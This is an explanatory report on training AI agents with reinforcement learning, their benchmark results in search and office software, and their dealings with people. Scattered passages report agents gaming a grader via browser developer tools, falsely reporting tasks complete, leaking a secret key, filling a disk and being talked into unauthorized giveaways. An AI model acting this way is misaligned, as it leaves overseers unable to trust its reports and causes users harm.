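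The leading American companies publish little about how they train their best agents, but a team at Amazon has described a smaller project in detail in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team started with a public base model with 106 billion parameters and trained it to imitate about nine million examples of chats, solutions and tool use. They then put it through seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with reasoning and coding and ending with open-ended answers. They generally left the rewards that were easiest to game until late, so that the model would have less time to learn to game them.

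| Stage | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Tau2-Retail (serving a simulated shop's customers) | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| General agent | MCP-Atlas (using many tools) | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real programs) | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Coding agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working by typed command) | 38.8% | 40.2% |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 34.2% | 37.2% |

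Most of these gains are modest. Before the search stage, the model already scored 34.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 22.7% for the finished version sold by the base model's developer. By then it had learned much of what it knew about searching, probably from the nine million examples. The gain on SWE-bench Verified had disappeared by the end of training, when the score was back at 65.6%. Every stage changes the same weights, so training on one task can undo progress on another. A company with far more computing power might gain more from each stage, but it would face the same problem.

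### How developers build the checks

An agent can practise a skill in this way only if a developer finds a way to mark it automatically.

For search, developers can write questions by starting from the answer and working backwards. A developer might pick a small box maker, look up the town it started in, and then find an unusual fact about the town, such as who designed its bridge. The question then asks which box maker started in the town whose bridge this engineer designed. The agent has to identify the bridge before it can look for the company, but the verifier only has to compare the agent's answer with the company's name. The developer must make sure that no other company fits the description, or training will penalize correct answers.

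The web that agents train on also differs from the real one. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a search agent that trains with live search results and web pages. To keep training stable, its developers stored the results of past queries, filtered out advertisements, and removed quotation marks from queries because quoted queries often returned nothing. A deployed agent may have to deal with these problems itself.

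When an agent uses software, the verifier can inspect the state of the software afterward. For example, the developer gives the agent a copy of an accounting program, asks it to correct an invoice, and then checks the database for the new amount, regardless of which buttons the agent clicked. A careful check also confirms that nothing else has changed, because otherwise an agent that corrects one invoice and deletes another would get full reward.

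Training an agent to communicate requires a second language model to play the customer. The developer gives this model a goal, such as flying a day later, and some facts, such as a booking reference, and the agent has to find these out by talking to it. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with how it would look if the agent had acted correctly. This shows whether the agent changed the right booking, but not whether it was rude. Developers can have an AI reviewer grade the agent's manners against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys rubrics of this kind.

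*SearchEyes* calls the shortage of good practice environments a central bottleneck. It lists several projects that try to generate them automatically, including CUA-Gym and Gym-Anything, which build environments for computer use and other software. Developers can also combine existing tasks into new ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two maths problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Training on these pairs also raised scores on chains of three problems, from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest.

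Joining old problems together makes longer ones, but it doesn't teach an agent anything about how a supplier behaves. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a future where AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a training environment but still disappoints outside it. He thinks this is unlikely, because models trained by reinforcement learning already do better on some things they didn't practise.

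### The returns to more computing power

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs) to find out how scores rise as reinforcement learning continues. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat:

share of the total possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount needed to get half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, using 2M brings 80% of the gain, and using 4M brings 94%. After that, even a very large increase in computing power adds little.

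The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run on mathematics problems, and it closely matched the scores over the next 50,000. With their best training recipe, the fitted curve for a small model levelled off at a 61% success rate on problems held back from training.

That ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and the researchers found several ways to raise it. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A much larger model had a higher ceiling still, and passed the small model's score with a sixth of the computing power. So a developer who keeps training the same model on the same tasks will eventually stop making progress, but can make more by switching to a better base model or new tasks.

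The ceilings for office agents are unknown. The experiments used single answers to maths and coding problems, and the researchers left agents that act over many steps to future work. Even a high ceiling on average performance isn't enough for unsupervised work if the few remaining failures are serious.

### Does training add ability or bring it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the reinforcement learning methods then in use could only bring out what a base model already knew. If this is true of reinforcement learning in general, then pretraining sets the limit on what agents can do.

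Their evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its average single-attempt score rises from 2% to 54%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 92 of them at least once (1 − 0.98¹²⁸ = 0.92), while the trained model would solve only 60.

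Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning can make agents much more reliable. An agent asked to order boxes gets one attempt, so a manager has no use for one that succeeds once in 128 attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% is a huge improvement, whether or not the skill is new. The finding matters more for tasks the base model can't do at all, because training then has no successes to reinforce.

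Later experiments suggest that training does somewhat more than make the base model consistent. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from a difficult American maths competition, on which training had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly brought no improvement. They then let the base model write the text but substituted the trained model's next word wherever the two models preferred different ones, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

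So the trained model makes a few important choices that the base model wouldn't prefer. But training also made its outputs somewhat less varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

Developers can also give the model correct solutions to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by about half a point. The new ideas came from the stronger model, though, which fits Yue and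 colleagues' finding that models can gain new abilities by imitating stronger ones. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to copy and would have to get such solutions from people.

### Why agents may be different

Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training over many steps might add new abilities. Researchers have since tested this on agents, with somewhat mixed results. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, a survey published in April 2026, concluded that training had still largely failed to get past the limits of base models.

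Zhai, Shao and colleagues disagreed in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), based on a small experiment. They gave a base model and its trained version 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base model never did and failed on one that the base model had solved. The result was the same on 100 questions with two independent searches. In mathematics, which the training had left out, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three.

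Ten gains and two losses across the search questions would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, but the result for either kind of question alone could easily be luck. A model that learned by imitating expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved 73 of the questions with dependent searches, fewer than the base model (77) or the agent trained by reinforcement learning (81).

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage from training. On tests of programming, tool use, database queries and a simple grid game, their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew.

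This may be because success on a long task requires a long series of reasonable choices. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, one bad choice ruins the attempt, and the base model makes an acceptable choice at each step 80% of the time. The model then succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to show that it can do the task. If training raises the rate at each step to 98%, the agent succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already make each choice, but the user now has an agent that can complete a task it almost never completed before. On tasks like this, it makes little practical difference whether training added an ability or brought out an existing one.

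Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agent's strength was recovering from mistakes, rather than making better choices at every step. When they put the trained agent and the base model in the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in the grid game. Just after an error, however, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. In programming, it then finished the task in 38.5% of such cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. When the researchers allowed only a few steps, the trained agents' advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared.

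Training that rewards only the final result teaches an agent to repair its mistakes more than to avoid them. This is a serious weakness for office work, where an agent that misreads a price can correct the spreadsheet later but can't unsend an order. In the grid game, accurate scores for each move largely fixed the problem, but few real tasks come with a correct score for every step. Varying the number of steps allowed during training also improved results under both tight and generous limits. All these experiments used small models, so the best agents may behave differently.

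New abilities can also come from combining old ones. An agent might know how to search and how to fill in a spreadsheet but still fail at a task that needs both. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned simple functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one function to the result of another. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that training could create new combinations, but only when the model had already learned the separate skills well enough.

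Other results are less encouraging. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training took models from combining two steps to combining three to five, but achieved nothing if the model had never seen an example of steps being combined. *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero on most maths problems that needed a new kind of strategy. These studies suggest that reinforcement learning works best when the base model already has the component skills and has seen them combined in a similar way. That is probably the case for comparing suppliers' prices, which people have written about at length, but less likely for a particular firm's unwritten way of choosing between suppliers.

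### How little a long attempt reveals

Reinforcement learning also gives a model very little information to learn from. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares it with pretraining, which gives the model feedback on its prediction of every token (a word or part of a word). Ord estimates that each token provides at most about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A pass or fail mark provides at most one bit, and only at the end of the attempt.

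In 2025, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem could easily take 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or two would take a million. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would therefore provide roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining does. Training on month-long projects would provide even less information per token.

The amount of information also depends on how predictable the result is. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its mark carries this many bits on average:

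−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 bits at 99%, and 0.01 bits at 99.9%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time therefore learns about a twelfth as much from each attempt as one that succeeds half the time. This gives some support to Karpathy's view that each further nine of reliability takes as much work as the last, and suggests that each could take more work than the last.

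Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. Developers can give partial credit, so an agent can learn from finding two of the three suppliers. Information also differs in value, and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to doubt the argument. If most of the improvement lies in a few choices, a model may not need much information to learn them.

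Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits how many skills a model learns more than how well it learns each one. Reinforcement learning can make a model superb at the tasks it practises, while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody was targeting. If he is right, developers will need practice environments for far more kinds of office work than they have built so far.

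### Did progress slow down in 2026?

Reinforcement learning used very little computing power at first. When it uses 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much of it raises the total computing power for training by about 9%. Once the two use the same amount, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) argued that the leading companies were close to that point. Using OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that raising a maths score from 20% to 80% took either about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much computing power for the model to think about each question. Ord expected one or two more jumps in ability before further training of this kind became too expensive, leaving longer thinking as the main way to use more computing power.

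A shortage of information doesn't by itself explain such poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pretraining to teach the same thing, improvement would start later, but each further tenfold increase would help just as much. Returns get worse when each attempt needs more computing power, as happens when a model learns to think for longer. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training rounds, 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many rounds, each ten times as long.

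Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. An agent that is too expensive to use for ordering boxes this year may be cheap enough next year. Epoch AI also points out that harder tasks often need more steps, so some of the extra thinking comes from doing more work.

In early 2026, some people who accepted the argument about cost predicted that METR's time horizon would go back to doubling about every seven months by the end of the year, after doubling roughly twice as fast in 2024 and 2025. The best models have since become too capable for METR's January tasks to measure well, so nobody can check this precisely, but there is little sign of a slowdown. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as before. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's new model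 scored 74.2% on a programming test called Deep-SWE, up from 54.4% for its predecessor.

The prediction that overall progress would slow in 2026 therefore looks wrong so far. Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning. His argument assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026. Better pretraining gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from, and could account for much of the acceleration. Companies may also have found more efficient ways to train, or spent more on thinking time. They don't publish enough about how they use their computing power for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

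### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would repeat Khatri and colleagues' study with agents. A developer would train one base model on office tasks that take a person several hours, use the first half of the run to predict the second, and publish the estimated ceiling on the agent's success rate. If the ceiling were 85%, more training of the same kind wouldn't make the agent safe to leave unsupervised. Repeating the run once with a stronger base model and once with ten times as many environments would show which change raised the ceiling more.

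Companies could help test Ord's argument by disclosing how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning in each generation of models. The clearest evidence against it would be a series of agents built on the same base model, each with ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last, that kept improving by similar amounts even after this training used more computing power than pretraining.

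To settle the dispute over new abilities, researchers would need to repeat the small-model experiments on the strongest models. They could choose tasks that the base model never completes in thousands of attempts, even though it can do each step separately, and check that no similar task appears in its training data. They should count mistakes that can't be undone as failures, even when the agent finishes the task. An agent that still succeeded almost every time, in programs it had never practised with, would be strong evidence for the early dates.

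## How well agents now search and use software

AI agents can now find most obscure facts that have a clear answer, and the best of them do short jobs in office software almost without error. But they still finish fewer than half of the computer jobs that would take a person an hour or two. Published scores for these longer jobs run as high as 78%, but they include credit for partly finished work.

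### Finding obscure facts

OpenAI's BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find but easily checked facts, has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent couldn't solve them.

Agents improved quickly after that. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists 2025 scores of 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 68.9% for its ChatGPT Agent. In the first half of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 84.3%, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 91.5%, compared with 90.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5.

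The leaders are now too close to rank, since a gap of 0.7 points is only about nine questions out of 1,266. Scores also depend on the search tools. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, tested Opus 5 with several search set-ups, and the best one scored 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%).

High scores can also take a lot of searching. Opus 5 had a budget of ten million tokens, according to Steel.dev, and using all of it on one question could cost around $100 at the model's usual prices. Several agents working together do better than one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

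BrowseComp is a good test of persistence, and agents have nearly mastered it. But an agent could score 100% on it and still write a poor report on box suppliers, for instance by quoting a price that the cited page doesn't support.

### Short computer tasks

OSWorld tests agents on simple computer tasks. Each agent gets a Linux computer and an instruction, and a program checks the result. When XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the test in April 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to the lab's *OSWorld* page. Operator scored 38% in early 2025.

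XLANG Lab repaired the OSWorld test in July 2025 after users had reported about 300 problems (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). That December, Simular (2025), which builds computer-use agents, announced a score of 72.6%, just above the human score. By mid-2026, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 78.7% and 85.4% in R&D World's table. By August, the best agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official rankings.

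These scores don't show that agents use computers better than people do. The human figure comes from the original tasks, and people might do better on the repaired ones. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and that an agent can do much of the work in another 30% by writing a script. Success on nearly half of the tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use screens and menus. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the highest score an agent could legitimately earn may be close to 90%.

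### Workflows of an hour or two

In June 2026, the lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow.

In one workflow, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules in a PDF, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent must also ask the user, simulated by a language model, to clear up an inconsistency.

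When the agent stops, the scoring system checks the state of the computer against a list of requirements, with an average of 27 per task. Programs determine nearly 90% of the score, and an AI reviewer determines the rest. Two people also worked through every task to make sure it was possible. The tasks are only partly a sample of real office work, because a small team wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, official documentation and practice with the software.

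The test measures full completion, which is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of credit it earns. In June the best agent, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, at about $26 per task.

Opus 4.8's failed attempts were, on average, far from complete. It finished 20.6% of tasks, which account for 20.6 points of its partial score of 54.8. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish, on which it earned about 43% of the available credit.

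GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Agents often failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message or didn't check the finished work, and seldom because they couldn't click a button or write code. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old ones. Every agent spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

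Some agents also did damage while working. One uploaded a software project with a secret access key in it. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A manager who looked only at the finished work might not notice either problem.

### The 73% reported in August

On 28 August, Simular announced that its agent, Sai, had reached 28.25% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 (*Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs*, 2026). The "73% success rate" in the same announcement is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with June's 20.6%.

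Other prominent scores from the summer and autumn are partial too. Steel.dev, which records how each company ran the test, lists 70.6% for Opus 5, 62.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 77.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1's run. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, also a partial score, covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

The next table gives both scores for the agents that have them.

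| Agent | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Original, June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | 2.0, August | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Opus 5, first run | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | August, with changes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Sai | 2.1, October | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| Opus 5, second run | 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

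The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that is a partner in the project.

The best full-completion score has slightly more than doubled since June, from 20.6% to 44.3%, but part of that increase probably comes from changes to the test. Opus 5 scored 13 percentage points higher in its second run than in its first, although the model was the same. Sai gained about as much between August and October, when it moved to version 2.1, though Simular may have improved Sai in the meantime. If Opus 5's first run used an earlier version of the test, the change in the test could account for more than half of the rise in the best score.

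At least one change to the grading made the test stricter. In one task, a simple browser game, Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and typed in a winning score. The old grader accepted this, but the current one gives zero to any agent that opens those tools.

Even without the second run, the rise from 20.6% to 31.4% between one Anthropic model and the next is a large improvement, about 12 more finished workflows out of 108. The partial scores of over 70% are harder to interpret, because a user may get very little from a workflow that is 70% done. In one of Simular's examples, a vaccine booking, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly typed "Jennifer" for a patient whose records said "Jeniffer", and the website accepted it. Opus 4.7 overlooked the required gap between doses, left out one of the four bookings and then reported that everything was booked.

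### Short jobs in Excel, Word and PowerPoint

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 8 December, tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Microsoft's office programs. Each task came with a short brief and some files to edit. The agents saw only screenshots, not the text behind the page, and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. A program then checked the saved files item by item.

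GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. This score also includes partial credit, but with so few points lost it can't be far from full completion. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that involved following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. The firm had wanted to publish a benchmark but couldn't find a fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

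In 2025, Operator spent more than half an hour trying to fill a basket with groceries and failed. Astra now averages about a minute and a half per office task, counting only the time it spends generating output.

Artificial Analysis also had the models do the same tasks by editing the files with code instead of using a browser. With code, the top models scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for a smaller OpenAI model. A firm that lets an agent work on its files directly therefore has little reason to make it use the screen. Computer use matters most for software that an agent can't access any other way, such as an old supplier portal.

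The remaining mistakes are hard to spot because agents usually don't report them. Of 400 completed attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting the work as done without mentioning any limitation. This figure doesn't show how often agents make mistakes, and the attempts may come mostly from weaker models, since the best ones lost so few points. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models the firm examined closely.

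The agents weren't necessarily being dishonest, since they may not have noticed their errors. Developers are making progress against false reports, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But an agent that misreads £1.30 as £1.80 without noticing would still report the wrong price.

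### Is computer use still far behind programming?

In 2025 METR compared time horizons across several kinds of work. Horizons were growing exponentially in other fields as well as in software, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Computer use had some of the shortest horizons, which METR's January note put at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

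Nobody has published an update to that comparison, but OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough one. Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon on that test must be shorter than 45 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The software horizon was therefore at least 16 times as long in the first half of 2026, or at least seven times as long if its true value was at the bottom of METR's range.

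Opus 5 later completed 44% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours on OSWorld 2.0, which suggests a horizon of very roughly an hour. By then the best models' horizons on software tasks had passed 16 hours, the most that METR's January tasks can measure. Computer use probably still trails by a factor of ten or more. The gap may have narrowed, but the two tests are too different for a confident comparison. OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, and its designers filled it with things that agents find difficult.

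A single time horizon may also be the wrong way to describe computer use, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Yuan and colleagues found that, averaged across five models, 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. Difficulty can depend on whether the screen stays still. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

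For short jobs in ordinary office programs, however, the gap has nearly closed. A year earlier, few people would have expected agents to soon do spreadsheet tasks almost perfectly using only screenshots.

### Will longer workflows follow?

Agents that do short office tasks almost perfectly score much lower on long workflows, which suggests that a long workflow is not simply a series of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the office tasks and 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests longer workflows. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97% and 70.5%. Both tests give partial credit. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to clicking, typing or saving in the office tasks, but it scored 69.2% on the longer workflows.

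Some of that drop comes from unfamiliar software, since OSWorld 2.0 includes video editors and engineering design programs. Much of the rest probably comes from the failures Yuan and colleagues describe, such as losing track of a rule read two hundred steps earlier, and more practice at clicking won't fix those.

Other late-2026 tests also suggest that agents now have less trouble operating a program than deciding, for example, what a spreadsheet should contain. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%. The best rates it lists for two other tests are 25.1% for financial work that involves gathering and analysing evidence, and 30.5% for insurance decisions based on incomplete evidence from several sources.

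But low scores on new benchmarks make the problem look worse than it is. Benchmark builders tend to keep the tasks that current agents fail, because a test that every agent passes can't rank them. Artificial Analysis dropped its office benchmark for that reason but still published the results. Many other firms may have found ordinary tasks that agents do well and never written about them.

There are also good reasons to expect fast progress on long workflows. The best score on the original OSWorld rose from 12% to the human level in 20 months. If OSWorld 2.0 took as long, agents would be completing most of its workflows by about February 2028. Developers are also working on the weaknesses. OpenAI's programming agent can now keep notes and search the earlier parts of a long job, instead of relying on a summary that may omit an important detail. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models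 at taking in new instructions without losing the original request.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody has yet shown much success on the longest tasks. An average score can double because agents finish more of the 40-minute workflows, even if they still finish almost none of the three-hour ones. The published results for Opus 5 and Sai don't separate short workflows from long ones, so it is unclear which have improved.

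### How the three camps can read these results

The recent pace of progress supports forecasts of reliable agents by 2028. In under two years, agents went from often failing at basic office tasks to doing them almost perfectly. The remaining faults, such as forgetting and failing to check, are also ones that researchers, human or AI, can measure and work on.

The order of progress mostly fits the view that checkable work comes first. BrowseComp answers and edited spreadsheets are easy for a developer to mark, and agents have nearly mastered both. But programs can also mark most of OSWorld 2.0, so people who hold this view should expect agents to master it fairly soon too. If that happens in 2027, it will fit the fast forecasts just as well as this view. Greenblatt's idea that an agent must be able to check its own work on the job looks weaker after the office study, because the agents there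 had no correct file to compare theirs with. His idea may still explain why agents struggle with longer jobs, where an unnoticed mistake has more time to spread.

The office results weaken the case that reliable agents are a decade or more away. In October 2025, Karpathy listed poor computer use among the faults that he said would take about ten years to work through, and Su thought that the lack of recordings of people at work might hold agents back for a long time. On short tasks in common programs, neither obstacle held agents back for much more than a year.

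OSWorld 2.0 doesn't test Su's argument about unwritten preferences, because it puts everything an agent needs somewhere in the files, the accounts or the simulated user's answers. In a real office, only the manager may know some of it. The 349 unreported failures also support the slow camp, because a firm that can't rely on an agent's account of its own work has to keep paying someone to check the work.

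## How well agents deal with people and with other agents

In simulations, agents now handle most routine customer requests correctly, but in trials with real people they have given away a shop's stock, billed strangers for work nobody had done, and turned away customers who wanted to pay. Agents that work in teams can also copy one another's bad behavior.

### Why communication is harder than search

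A supplier reacts to what an agent says, whereas a web page stays the same however the agent reads it. If the agent mentions that the firm needs its boxes by Friday, the supplier has a reason to keep the price up. The supplier may also bluff, or keep quiet about things the agent doesn't know, such as how much stock is unsold.

This makes agents hard to compare. If two agents write to a supplier in different words, they will get different replies, so from the second message onwards they are doing different tasks, whereas two search agents can answer the same question.

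Mistakes are also harder to repair once an agent has sent a message. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents were skilled at recovering from errors, but that skill is less useful here.

### Tests with simulated customers

Developers use simulated customers to test agents as well as to train them. In *τ-bench* (2024), the agent has to follow a written company policy, and the simulated customer can't see what the agent does with its tools. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

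*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that, to pass, an agent must produce a correct final database and include all the information the customer needed in its messages, which a program searches for the expected text.

*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company whose customers can also take actions. In technical support, for instance, the agent may have to get the customer to change a setting on their own phone and then work out whether they did.

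Amazon's Rufus-Air model scored 83.8% on the shop tasks in τ²-bench this year. Small differences between agents on such tests mean little, because the margin of error is large. For example, a score of 80% on 50 airline tasks has a margin of about 11 percentage points either way.

The text search used in marking could also pass a reply that states the right refund and then adds something false. Each task was designed to have a single correct outcome, so the tests leave out requests with several defensible answers, which often need more judgement.

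The simulated customers are a more serious weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real people on τ-bench's 165 tasks and found that the two behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. A simulated customer starts with a clear brief, while a real one may have lost the booking reference or change their mind halfway through. A real customer might also help a struggling agent by rephrasing the request, so scores from simulations could be too high or too low. A shop can't tell from a score of 84% with simulated customers how many real ones would get what they asked for.

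### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version lost money, partly because staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most useful changes. After these changes, the business rarely made a weekly loss.

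Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots.

Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. It also offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent, they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5,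 a live fish and everything else it had in stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Most people who buy a snack at work aren't trying to break the system, as those testers were. By the end of 2025, the best models could run Andon Labs' vending machines at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). That is fast progress, given that *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) had found a few months earlier that none of the company's agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. But in the second phase, people still rescued Claudius from awkward situations, and it had to check with a person before buying anything.

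### Larger businesses

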